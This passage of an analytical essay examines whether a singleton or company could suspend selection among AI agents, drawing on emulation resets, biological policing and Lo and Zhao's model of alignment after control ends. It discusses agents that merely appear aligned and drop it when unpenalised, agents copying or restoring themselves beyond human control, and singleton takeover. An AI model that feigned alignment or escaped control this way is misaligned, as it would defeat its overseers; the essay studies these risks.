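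An AI company would also have to overcome its own government, which could seize its data centres. Anyone who wanted to control selection everywhere would have to find rival agents on private computers. Leading American models are only a few months ahead of the best public ones, and that lead would not be enough to do any of this unless AI began to improve so fast that a few months made an enormous difference.

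### A winner shaped by the race

If a system became a singleton by winning a race, the race would already have influenced its values. Assadi similarly argues that competition can change what the competitors want, so even if someone later stops it and chooses the future deliberately, the choice reflects values that competition produced. In the worst case, the winner would be a coherent maximizer. Selection would have ended, but a single maximizer would hold all the power, which is what suspending selection was supposed to prevent.

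The damage the race does depends partly on how long it lasts. With the 5% advantage and monthly rounds, maximizers would grow from 10% of the population to 17% after one year and 67% after five. An authority that took over after a year would inherit a population that was still mostly shard-like. But these figures describe the whole population, and the winner of the race is unlikely to be typical of it.

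One reply is that an agent can compete ruthlessly without coming to value ruthlessness. Assadi describes groups that might compete well for strategic reasons and turn to their own values once they were safe. This is possible but takes unusual patience and self-control. In a shard-like agent, years of fighting for resources would probably strengthen the drives that the fighting rewarded. The agents best able to wait would be those that already had a stable long-term goal, so this reply is less reassuring about maximizers than about greedy governments.

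A better reply is that a singleton need not come from a race. States might create one by agreement, perhaps after a catastrophe, as they created the League of Nations and the United Nations after the world wars. They would face all the obstacles to a treaty and would also have to give up their independence. Shulman advises starting earlier, by selecting and testing the first copied minds for benevolence, so that any singleton they later formed would be closer to human values.

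### Rivalry among copies and factions

A singleton could still face internal competition after eliminating its outside rivals. It would probably run an enormous number of agents, and some versions might spread at the expense of others, or a faction might try to seize control. Bostrom accepts this and says that a singleton could be sure of its stability only if it regulated its internal affairs closely enough to prevent such challenges.

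Shulman explains how copied minds might do so. He considers software that emulates human brains closely enough to do human work. Related emulations could form groups, which he calls superorganisms, whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A member would accept deletion if another copy carried on the work. The group could save a worker's state when it was most alert, run a new copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy before it got tired or bored.

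The same method could keep values from changing. The group could test a saved mind thoroughly for loyalty, then use billions of copies of it to staff an army, a police force or a civil service. Each copy would work for a short time before an identical one replaced it, so none would have long enough to develop different opinions. Because the copies wouldn't vary in loyalty, selection couldn't act on it. Frequent resets would also stop changes within each copy, which the Price equation's transmission term measures, from building up.

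However, Shulman expects superorganisms to use copying for experiments too. They might teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, build the next generation from those that performed best, and delete the rest. This would be a fairly harsh form of selection, and it might change loyalty along with productivity, as accuracy changed along with brevity in the token market of Pilgrim and colleagues. A singleton could avoid this by giving up the experiments, because with no rivals it could do without the gains in productivity.

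Resets also limit learning, because a copy can't learn much from recent experience that it regularly forgets, and some jobs take years to learn. Bostrom suggests a gentler safeguard for agents that need to grow. An agent could appoint others it trusted, perhaps including an earlier copy of itself, and authorize them to reverse any change that it would not have approved of beforehand.

Factions with different ancestors could each be stable and still want to get rid of the others, so Shulman proposes joint inspection teams containing copies from every ruling lineage. Each member could raise the alarm separately, messages would have to be short and public, and regular resets would stop the inspectors from using what they had learned to plan an attack. He thinks such arrangements could join several superorganisms into a single global authority.

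Shulman argues that superorganisms would be so productive that they could price more self-concerned emulations out of the market for computing power. A superorganism could act like one agent with one set of aims, even though each member was a copy of a human brain with mixed motives. Competition might therefore produce a group that is close to a coherent maximizer without making its individual members much more coherent.

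### How long and how far a singleton could rule

Assadi remarks that even a world government lasting a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time before the Earth can no longer support life. If it then broke up into rival states, competition would shape the rest of that time. Assadi also cites the economist Robin Hanson's worry about "rot", the tendency of firms, legal systems and software to get worse with age. A world government would have no competitors to expose or replace its failing parts.

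However, Assadi notes that some of the reasons human institutions change may not apply to machines. Rulers die, and their successors disagree with them. AI systems have no natural lifespan, and their operators might be able to restore them to an earlier state if their goals drifted.

Governing space colonies presents a different difficulty, because a signal could take thousands of years to reach a distant one. Bostrom proposes sending only colonists with a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, including a law that any descendants must have the same desire. The checks on each new generation would improve with technology, and the probability of defection would approach zero. The singleton could also wait to settle space until it knew how to do this safely.

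Improving the checks over time would greatly reduce the long-run risk of defection. If the chance of a defection stayed at one in a thousand per century, a singleton would have only a 37% chance of getting through 100,000 years without one. If the chance started there but halved every century, the total risk would stay below 0.2% however long the singleton lasted. Nobody knows how to build colonists like this, and Bostrom admits that the proposal may seem technologically daunting. A single defection could restart the competition, especially if the rebels spread faster than the colonists who obeyed.

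### The danger of concentrated power

A lasting singleton could be terrible for the people living under it. Bostrom writes that "all the eggs are in one basket", and lists the protections that people would lose because there would be no other states. At present, a badly run state may fall behind its neighbours or provoke them to intervene. Its people may leave, or see that others live better and demand the same.

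Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could be more stable than any national one. It could stagnate without falling behind rivals, and stagnation might help it, because its leaders could forbid all change instead of working out which changes threatened them. The copied minds Shulman describes would make repression easier, since a government could assign a loyal copy to watch each resident. Shulman notes that such a force could equally protect a liberal constitution.

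Bostrom answers that a singleton need not be oppressive. It could be democratic, limit itself to a few laws, and keep different societies going within it, which would restore some of the lost protections. He also argues that a world without a singleton has a similar danger, because one state or one person might gain an overwhelming advantage and take everything. People who had set up a fair authority beforehand would be safer from such a takeover.

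These replies show that a good singleton is possible, but not that people would get one or could fix one that turned bad. Harmful competition usually leaves some time to respond, whereas a bad singleton could use its initial power to prevent any response. Bostrom ends the 2004 paper by arguing that even if only a singleton could avert a catastrophe in the long run, it doesn't follow that anyone should promote one now, since a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

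### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

No singleton has ever existed, but Japan came somewhat close on a smaller scale. The warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi unified the country in the late sixteenth century, after more than a century of civil war. The Tokugawa family then governed as military rulers, or shoguns, from 1603 to 1867. They faced almost no serious war after 1638, and they controlled firearms, which had helped decide the earlier wars.

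Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the case famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). In Perrin's account, the Japanese adopted guns in the sixteenth century, improved them, and by 1575 had shown that guns could beat swords. After 1637 they turned away from guns for more than 200 years, until an American fleet arrived. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". The book appealed to people who hoped the world might give up nuclear weapons in the same way.

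Historians of Japan have rejected much of this account. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese scholars found guns in villages all over the country. Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain, villagers had more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while the warriors had 200. Hideyoshi's 1588 order to confiscate weapons mentioned guns, but officials mostly used it to stop commoners from carrying swords, which were supposed to mark out the warrior class.

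On this evidence, Japan restrained the use of guns much more than their ownership. Villagers used them to hunt and to scare boar and deer away from crops. Village leaders decided who could be trusted with one and kept records for the local lord. Enomoto credits unification with much of the restraint. Once courts and lords could settle disputes, villagers had less need to arm themselves against their neighbours. In 1610 the government also threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water. Lords and protesting villagers seem to have had an informal understanding not to shoot at each other.

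Yet Perrin was partly right about the development of guns. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how the shogunate allowed gun-making at only one major centre from 1607, put a magistrate in charge and paid the gunsmiths whether they made guns or not. It later restricted other centres too. At Sakai, output fell from nearly 3,900 guns in 1653 to about 500 or fewer a year by around 1700. The Japanese knew about flintlocks, a newer kind of gun, from 1643, but used them only as gifts and curiosities.

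It is less clear whether the government or peace caused this stagnation. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes the researcher Alexander Astroth, who argues that the shogunate deliberately ended the making and improvement of guns, and that guns had not simply become irrelevant. *The Gunpowder Age* (Imperial & Global Forum, 2016), a review of a book by the historian Tonio Andrade, attributes China's lack of progress in guns before the Opium Wars to a long period of relative peace. European guns improved during the same period because of a century of warfare. This suggests that peace alone can slow a weapon's development considerably, though the shogunate's controls may have slowed it further in Japan.

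The shogunate had to control its rivals to keep the peace. It required the regional lords to travel regularly to the capital, Edo, with a costly retinue, and to leave their wives and heirs there, effectively as hostages. Guards at checkpoints on the main roads searched for weapons being brought into Edo and hostages trying to leave. These measures gave the shogunate something like Bostrom's first power within Japan, although the lords kept a good deal of autonomy in their own domains.

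Distance protected Japan from most outside threats. During its period of isolation from the 1630s, Japan still traded with the Dutch, Chinese, Koreans and others, and Wigen describes historians' growing objection to the idea of a closed country. The policy on guns probably survived because no foreign power was both willing and able to attack, rather than because Japan lacked foreign contact. In Assadi's terms, Japan had a defensive advantage as well as a central government, so the case can't show that a central government alone would have been enough.

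The advantage ended in 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry brought American warships into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan's guns had barely changed in two centuries, while European and American guns had kept improving. The shogunate was too weak to rearm the country alone, so it had to let the lords rearm their own domains. Two of these domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, led the forces that overthrew the shogunate in 1868. This fits Bostrom's claim about local powers fairly well, since Japan could hold back competition at home but remained subject to competition among states.

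In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a general account of this kind of pattern, which he called military–economic adaptationism. It holds that military and economic competition limits which combinations of technology and social organization can last. Dafoe also argued that the scale of analysis matters. In a study of one village or one century, people may appear to choose their technology freely, but over larger areas and longer periods competition may rule out most of the choices. Japan's choice lasted about two centuries and was confined to one group of islands.

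Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that states adopt new technology faster when competition makes them afraid of attack or coercion. But *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* holds that competition alone can't explain why Europeans developed gunpowder weapons further than anyone else. Political incentives, military conditions and learning by doing also mattered. Assadi, drawing on Dafoe, adds that when technology changes quickly, selection may not have time to produce the institutions best suited to it. If progress eventually slows, competition could have more influence than it does today.

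Guns are an imperfect stand-in for AI agents because they can't copy themselves, hide from an inspector or help their owners design better ones. Even so, the shogunate never got rid of illegal guns, and was still issuing edicts and sending inspectors to find them in the early nineteenth century. A worldwide singleton would face no foreign fleet, but it would have to watch its defeated rivals for as long as it lasted. Satsuma and Chōshū, whose lords had been on the losing side in 1600, led the overthrow of the shogunate in the 1860s.

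## What keeps competition suspended and what happens when it resumes

The Tokugawa shoguns kept the peace for about two and a half centuries. Animal bodies have suppressed competition among their own cells for more than half a billion years, and some insect colonies have suppressed it among their members for tens of millions. Biologists call it policing when a group suppresses competition among its own members. A singleton would have to police its own agents, and so would a company that wanted to stop selection internally.

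### A lottery among chromosomes

Most of an animal's cells carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, but an egg or sperm carries only one. In meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, both copies normally have the same chance of getting in. A gene therefore can't spread by keeping the other copy out of eggs and sperm, so it spreads only if the animal has more offspring, which helps the animal's other genes just as much.

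In *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Frank (2003) suggests that fair meiosis was the first biological problem to be understood as repression of competition. In terms of the Price equation, fair meiosis makes the slope of fitness against the trait zero inside the body, much as drawing lots for fishing sites reduced it among the boats at Alanya.

Some chromosomes get around the lottery that normally gives each of a pair an even chance of being inherited. While it is rare, a gene that reaches 90% of its carriers' offspring instead of half will spread even if it cuts the number of those offspring by 40%. It reaches 54 of the remaining 60 offspring, whereas an ordinary gene would reach 50 out of 100. Genes elsewhere in the genome are passed on less because the carriers have fewer offspring, so selection favours any that restore the even chance. The biologist Egbert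 Leigh compared the genes in a genome to a parliament that stops small cabals from profiting at everyone else's expense.

Nearly every animal also starts life as a single cell, so its cells begin with the same genes and differ only through new mutations. This removes most of the variance that selection among those cells needs. Watson, Mills and colleagues point out in *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015) that the single-cell stage suppresses fitness differences among the cells of one body but leaves differences between bodies for selection to act on.

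Biologists have disagreed about whether this is enough. John Maynard Smith thought that new mutations were too rare to cause much conflict among cells. Leo Buss thought they were common enough that animals also needed to set aside, early in development, the cells that would become eggs and sperm. After that, a mutant cell that appeared elsewhere in the body could multiply but could not pass its mutation to the next generation.

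An AI company could copy both arrangements by starting every agent from one master file and never using a working agent as the parent of a new one. This is easier with software than with animals because software can be copied exactly. But agents would begin to differ as soon as they stored memories, so the company would also have to restart them often, as Shulman proposed for copied minds.

### Honeybee workers that eat eggs

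Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. A queen mates with 10 to 20 males, so most workers are half-sisters. If she mates with ten, a worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own sons, 0.25 to the queen's sons and only 0.15 on average to other workers' sons. Selection therefore favours both laying eggs and destroying the eggs other workers lay.

In experiments published in 1989, Ratnieks and Visscher found that honeybee workers discriminated strongly against male eggs laid by other workers. This policing is very effective, since only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son.

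Policing stops when a colony loses its queen and cannot replace her. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* that about 40% of the workers then lay eggs, compared with at most 0.1% in a colony with a queen. The workers waste time fighting and lay more eggs than the colony can raise. The colony rears a last batch of males and then dies out. So policing has kept workers from competing for a very long time without removing their ability to compete.

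Some workers also evade policing while it is still in force. Workers of the Cape honeybee, a South African variety, can lay eggs that other workers leave alone, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Workers of one Asian species enter queenless colonies, where policing has stopped, and lay eggs there.

### When policing pays

Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, asked how the first groups of cooperating molecules survived parasites that took from the group without contributing. His later paper sets out a simple model. Each member of a group puts some effort, z, into taking a larger share of the group's resources and some effort, a, into stopping such competition. If competing costs nothing in itself, a member's fitness is

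w = (1 − ca) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

Bars mean group averages, and c measures how much policing takes from a member. The first factor is what a member has left after policing. The second is its share of the resources, of which a fraction ā is divided equally and the rest in proportion to members' competitive effort. The third is the group's productivity, which falls as unpoliced competition rises.

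Without policing, each member's competitive effort settles at 1 − r, where r is the member's average relatedness to the group, including itself. In a group of ten unrelated members, r is 0.1, so each member's effort is 0.9 and the group produces only 10% of what it could. Policing starts to spread when r is less than 1 − c, where c is the cost of policing, so in this group it would spread even if c were 0.8. It would seldom spread among close relatives, because they compete less to begin with.

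The model also shows why lifting controls later could be dangerous. Policing makes each unit of competitive effort less effective, so members put in more of it. With ten unrelated members and policing that suppresses 90% of competition, the equation gives a competitive effort of about 4.7, five times the level without policing. The group does well as long as the policing continues, but if it stopped suddenly, the competition would destroy everything the group produced. Frank compares this to a deep-sea fish, whose internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes it burst at the surface.

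Controls on AI agents could have a similar effect if companies kept looking for ways around them. When the controls ended, the agents would then be better at competing than they were at the start. But heavy policing can instead make a group's members less competitive if competing itself uses up resources. Developers might give up on evasion if they had to pay for every attempt.

### Cancer

A failure of policing among cells can cause cancer. Maley, Boddy and colleagues (2025), in *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer*, list six kinds of cooperation that complex bodies depend on: cells limit their own division, die when they should, share resources, divide up the work, maintain their surroundings and stay in place. A mutant cell that stops cooperating in one of these ways can leave more descendants within the body while harming the body. Complex multicellular life evolved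 independently at least ten times, and cancer or something like it occurs in all those lineages.

A cancer usually dies with its host, since few cancers can infect another animal. It still spreads because many generations of cells pass within the host's lifetime. A faction inside a singleton could similarly grow by means that would eventually ruin the whole system, including the faction.

Humans and mice get cancer about equally often, even though humans have far more cells and live much longer. If each cell carried the same risk, humans would get much more cancer than mice. Frank describes Leonard Nunney's explanation that larger and longer-lived animals evolve stricter controls on cell growth. By this reasoning, a singleton that ran billions of agents for thousands of years would need much better internal controls than a company that ran a hundred agents for a year.

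### Policing without rival groups

Nunney's explanation depends on competition between animals. Those with poor controls on cancer died young and left fewer offspring. Cancer is most common in old age, when animals have already had most of their offspring and natural selection does little to improve their defences. Frank explains policing in general the same way, since groups that repress competition among their members do better against other groups. Ending competition everywhere would therefore remove the pressure that produced the most durable examples of policing.

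The honeybee evidence is less clear on this point. If workers police one another by eating eggs because they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, the habit can spread without making the colony more productive. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, tested this explanation on 50 species of ants, bees and wasps. In 43 of them, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons, so relatedness gave them no reason to police. Yet in 30 of the 43, workers produced less than 10% of the males. Hammond and Keller concluded that policing evolved largely because unrestrained laying by workers makes a colony less efficient, which matters when colonies compete.

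Ratnieks and Wenseleers cite a later comparison of 90 species that gives relatedness a larger role. Workers' sons made up about 14% of males in species where workers were more closely related to one another's sons than to the queen's, but only 0.14% where the reverse was true. Both explanations could be partly right. Only the one based on efficiency requires competition between colonies, but some kind of natural selection produced the policing in either case.

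People can design policing deliberately instead of waiting for natural selection to produce it. The shogunate did this with its system of hostages and checkpoints, and engineers could do it with controls for AI agents. The strongest member of a group also has its own reasons to keep order. In an extension of Frank's model, members with more resources take over most of the policing because it takes a smaller share of what they have. The same reasoning could apply to a singleton, which would have more resources than anyone else.

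Maintaining the controls could be harder than designing them. Defences against cancer evolved as millions of animals with slightly different defences lived and died, but there would be only one singleton, and it might not survive its first serious failure. Watson and colleagues describe a similar problem for ecosystems. Where no selection acts on an ecosystem as a whole, evolution among its species seems as likely to make it fragile as resilient. A singleton could partly make up for having no rivals by staging attacks on itself. But the people or agents who staged them would need a reason to try hard, and rewarding the most successful attackers would create another competition.

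### Birds without predators

Even if the policing held, the agents could still change. Biologists call it relaxed selection when a pressure that maintained a trait weakens or disappears. The best-known examples are birds that settled on islands without predatory mammals. Rails, a family of ground-feeding birds, repeatedly lost the ability to fly on such islands. Wright, Steadman and Witt (2016), in *Predictable evolution toward flightlessness in volant island birds*, studied 366 populations in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Where predators were scarcer, even birds that could still fly had smaller flight muscles and longer legs.

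Flight muscles take a lot of energy to grow and maintain. On the islands, where predators no longer killed the slow birds, those that used less energy on flight had more for raising young. The selection pressure to save energy remained, with no pressure from predators to oppose it.

The brown tree snake reached Guam soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. Within about forty years it had eliminated most of the island's native forest birds, including all the wild Guam rails, which could not fly. Many of the other victims could fly but had no habits that protected them from a snake that climbed to their nests at night. Distance had protected the birds, as it had protected Japan before 1853, until outsiders reached them.

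Relaxed selection doesn't always remove a trait. The pronghorn, an antelope-like animal of the North American plains, can run at nearly 90 kilometres an hour, much faster than any of its current predators. The biologist John Byers attributes this speed to predators that died out more than 10,000 years ago, including a kind of American cheetah. If he is right, the pronghorn has kept an unnecessary ability for thousands of generations.

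AI agents could resemble either animal. A stored file doesn't wear out, so a grocery agent's skill at spotting dishonest sellers would not fade because those sellers had gone. But if the company kept trimming its computing costs, it might remove the checks that no longer seemed to catch anything, which would leave its agents easy to cheat when competition returned. A company that wanted its gentle agents to survive the end of a suspension would have to keep paying for defences they did not currently need.

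Luck alone could also change the population, as it did in the neutral condition of the simulated market, but how long this takes depends heavily on the number of agents. If copies are exact and a lottery decides which agents spread, one kind eventually takes over. Each kind's chance of doing so equals its initial share, so maximizers that started at 10% would take over one time in ten. If the lottery redrew the whole population every round, a takeover would take about 65 rounds on average with 100 agents and about 650,000 rounds with a million agents. Biased copying is therefore a much greater danger than luck in a large population.

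### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson thinks something like relaxed selection is happening to human cultures. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that the world once had many thousands of small, poor cultures, and that famine, disease and war removed those whose customs served them badly. Cultures are now far fewer, and they are large, rich and mostly at peace, so a bad custom seldom destroys one. Meanwhile customs change faster than before, partly because people admire activists who change them. When customs change quickly and few of the bad ones are removed, a culture will tend to become worse adapted.

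Hanson sees this problem only in norms and values that a whole society shares, because selection can act on these only if whole societies compete. Companies and technologies still vary and compete within each culture, so bad ones still fail. His main evidence is low fertility. More than half of the world's countries now have too few births to keep their populations steady without immigration. He expects that insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, could eventually replace today's dominant cultures.

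Hanson calls a custom maladaptive if it makes a culture less likely to last and spread, whether or not the custom is good. Birth rates, for example, have fallen partly because women have more education, better contraception and more say over their own lives, and few people would give these up to help their culture spread. Protecting gentle agents from competition means giving them slack, or room to depart from what competition rewards without being replaced. By Hanson's definition, using that slack would be maladaptive.

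As an account of how values change, Hanson's argument is harder to dismiss. When selection weakens, values may follow fashion, or whatever is easiest to teach, rather than what people would choose on reflection. A monopoly or a singleton would create the conditions Hanson describes in a stronger form, with one set of agents, no outside agents to compare them with, and developers who could change every copy at once. If a routine update made all the agents slightly more single-minded, there would be no unchanged agents left for comparison.

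### Preserving values on purpose

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *AGI and Lock-In*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of work that people can. They argue that an institution could use AGI to record a complicated set of values without losing any detail and to pursue those values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

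Preserving the record would be the easy part. Suppose the institution keeps copies of a trillion-bit file in 51 places. Each year, every bit in every copy has a 1% chance of flipping, and at the end of the year a majority vote among the copies corrects the errors. The chance of a lasting error in a billion years would be about one in 50 quadrillion. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far enough apart that no single fire or saboteur could reach most of them.

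A perfect record can still be hard to interpret. American judges argue about what eighteenth-century politicians meant even when nobody disputes the wording. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest also storing AI systems that understand the institution's founding values, or emulations of the founders' brains. Whenever a new question came up, the institution could run a fresh copy and ask what the values implied. It could also compare its working agents with the stored ones and replace any that had changed.

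The copy would not have lived through the intervening centuries, so it would be a reliable source on the original values but perhaps a poor judge of an unfamiliar world. Somebody would have to explain the situation to it and could influence its answer in doing so. The institution could reduce this risk by running many copies and having a different agent brief each one.

The argument concerns what would be technically possible. It requires AI systems that reliably pursue the chosen values, which nobody yet knows how to build, and an institution powerful enough to defeat every outside threat. Such an institution would be a singleton or close to one, with the dangers Bostrom described, and it would preserve cruel or mistaken values just as effectively as good ones.

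Hanson's argument is compatible with that of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. He describes how values drift when nobody is in charge of them and each generation copies them loosely from the last, while they describe what an institution could do to prevent change. However, the institution's founders would record the values they held at the time, which on Hanson's account might already have drifted. The founders could limit the damage by fixing only a few rules, such as a ban on agents that copy themselves, and leaving the rest open to revision.

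### Coherence without a rival

An agent might also become more coherent by thinking about its own goals. Grace argues that a wasteful agent has a reason to reform itself, and that reason exists even without competitors. Steve Omohundro had made a similar prediction in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) about AIs that can modify themselves.

Circular preferences clearly give an agent this kind of reason. Gaps in its preferences may do so too, despite Thornley's argument that an agent with gaps can avoid exploitation. Suppose a shard-like grocery agent cares about saving money and about birthdays, has no exchange rate between them, and makes a change only if it is no worse on either count. In March it could save $50 by ordering a slightly plainer cake. In June it could pay $10 more for a far better one. It turns down both, because the first is worse for the birthday and the second costs money. Accepting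 both would have left it $40 richer, with better birthdays overall.

Wentworth and Lorell use this kind of reasoning in the forum post *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can often gain by committing in advance to a policy for such trade-offs. To collect every such gain over a long series of choices, it has to trade money against birthdays at the same rate each time, which closes the gap in its preferences.

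An agent might never get this far, because in March it would have to foresee the choice in June, or at least expect similar ones. In a shard-like agent, the drive related to birthdays may be inactive while the agent reads a price list, so nothing would prompt the agent to look for the bargain. Without a rival, the agent could also miss such gains forever and still survive. People with plenty of leisure mostly remain inconsistent, although people can't edit their own drives and some AI agents might be able to.

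Reflection would also lead to a different result from the one Bostrom feared. An agent that bargained among its own drives would keep all of them, even those that didn't help it spread, and settle how much each was worth. The grocery agent would still buy the cake, and it could still stop shopping when the cupboards were full. It might become a coherent maximizer, but its ranking of outcomes would include most of what it had cared about before. Whether that was safe would depend on its original drives.

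Stopping competition alone would not prevent agents from changing their values through reflection, because these changes, like the routine updates in the earlier example, belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. Regular resets could prevent them, but would also stop an agent from noticing real mistakes in its values. A company might therefore prefer to let agents reflect and to decide for itself which of the resulting changes to keep, but it would then be acting as a selector again.

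### When control ends

A suspension might end because a treaty lapsed, a monopoly broke up or agents learned to copy themselves without permission. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao work out what would then happen to agents that people had bred to be helpful. In their model, an aligned agent again loses a fraction c of its copies, but self-directed agents no longer face a penalty.

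Alignment can still be an advantage at that point because it insures against shared failures. Agents that run on the same model and computers may all fail together, and people may choose to restore the ones that have been useful to them. Suppose such a failure happens with probability p in each round of copying, people restore only the agents that were behaving well, and agents can't restore themselves. Suppose also that behaving well reduces an agent's copies by a fraction c. A line of agents that behaves well a fraction f of the time then keeps a fraction f of its members after a failure and a fraction 1 − cf in a normal round. Its long-run growth is fastest when f = p/c. If failures happen in 5% of rounds and aligned agents make 10% fewer copies, the line grows fastest by behaving well half the time.

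Lo and Zhao prove that if a line with the best share exists when control ends, the population eventually settles at that share, whatever mixture the controllers left behind. Conditions after control ends determine which share is best. If the best share is zero, the least aligned type still present takes over.

The change can be fast. In their example, alignment costs 5% of an agent's copies, and people help aligned and self-directed agents equally. After 50 generations of agents, the number of fully aligned agents relative to self-directed ones has fallen to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8% of its starting value. A larger majority at the start delays the loss, as these shares of fully aligned agents show:

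| When control ends | After 50 generations | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 5% | 0.03% |
| 99.9% | 98.7% | 86% | 3% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is the exception because selection can't spread a type that doesn't exist. If controllers eliminated every self-directed agent, the result would last until a mistake, a retraining run or a malicious user created a new one.

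In three other cases, people keep favouring aligned agents when they restore systems after a failure, so selection still supports some alignment and the decline is much slower. The average agent behaves well at least 87% of the time during the first 50 generations. The populations eventually settle at 48%, 38% and 20%, taking a median of 600 to 2,200 generations to get close to those levels. In the model, people need a share of at least a third to avoid eventual decline as AI becomes more abundant, so the population that settles at 20% would look safe for a long time before it became dangerous.

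If agents had only appeared aligned, as they can in the penalty model, that appearance would vanish at once. They would no longer have a reason to look compliant, and nothing else about them would need to change.

People would also have to keep rewarding the right agents. Checking which agents have been helpful takes effort, but everybody shares the benefit, so each person does better by leaving the work to others. Frank describes the same difficulty with policing in animal groups. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who check disappear if they get no private benefit from it. Even with some private benefit, they may disappear unless enough others are already checking.

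Control may weaken without anyone deciding to end it. Lo and Zhao suppose that people can penalize AI systems only to the extent that they can still manage without them, and that keeping this independence reduces people's number of offspring by 30%. Independence then benefits them only when AI fails. In an example where people judge perfectly which agents deserve a penalty, they stay independent enough to favour compliant agents only if the chance of a serious AI failure is at least 12% per human generation. More reliable AI would therefore make people less able to control it. But people can value independence for other reasons, and governments could pay to preserve it, as they pay for armies in peacetime.

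To see how demanding these conditions are, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values for their model. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of them and enough for people to avoid decline in 2.4%. When people also gave helpful agents extra resources worth 20% of their normal output, the share in which selection favoured enough alignment to avoid decline rose to 36%. It reached 99.7% without those extra resources when failures were common, alignment put agents at little disadvantage, people judged agents accurately and little alignment was required. Nobody knows the real values, so these percentages are not forecasts, but they show that the outcome depends heavily on things people could change, especially how they reward helpful agents.

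The draws also assumed that agents couldn't restore themselves after a failure. When agents' capacity to restore themselves was a tenth of people's capacity to restore them, selection favoured no alignment at all in 95% of the combinations. Agents that could rent their own computers and keep their own backups might easily pass that level.

The timing of the rewards also matters. If people begin to favour aligned agents before control ends, selection supports alignment as soon as competition resumes. If they begin later, aligned agents first have to recover the share they lost in the meantime. In the example with a 5% handicap, aligned agents would need 50 generations to recover from a 50-generation delay, even if the new rewards gave them an equally large advantage.
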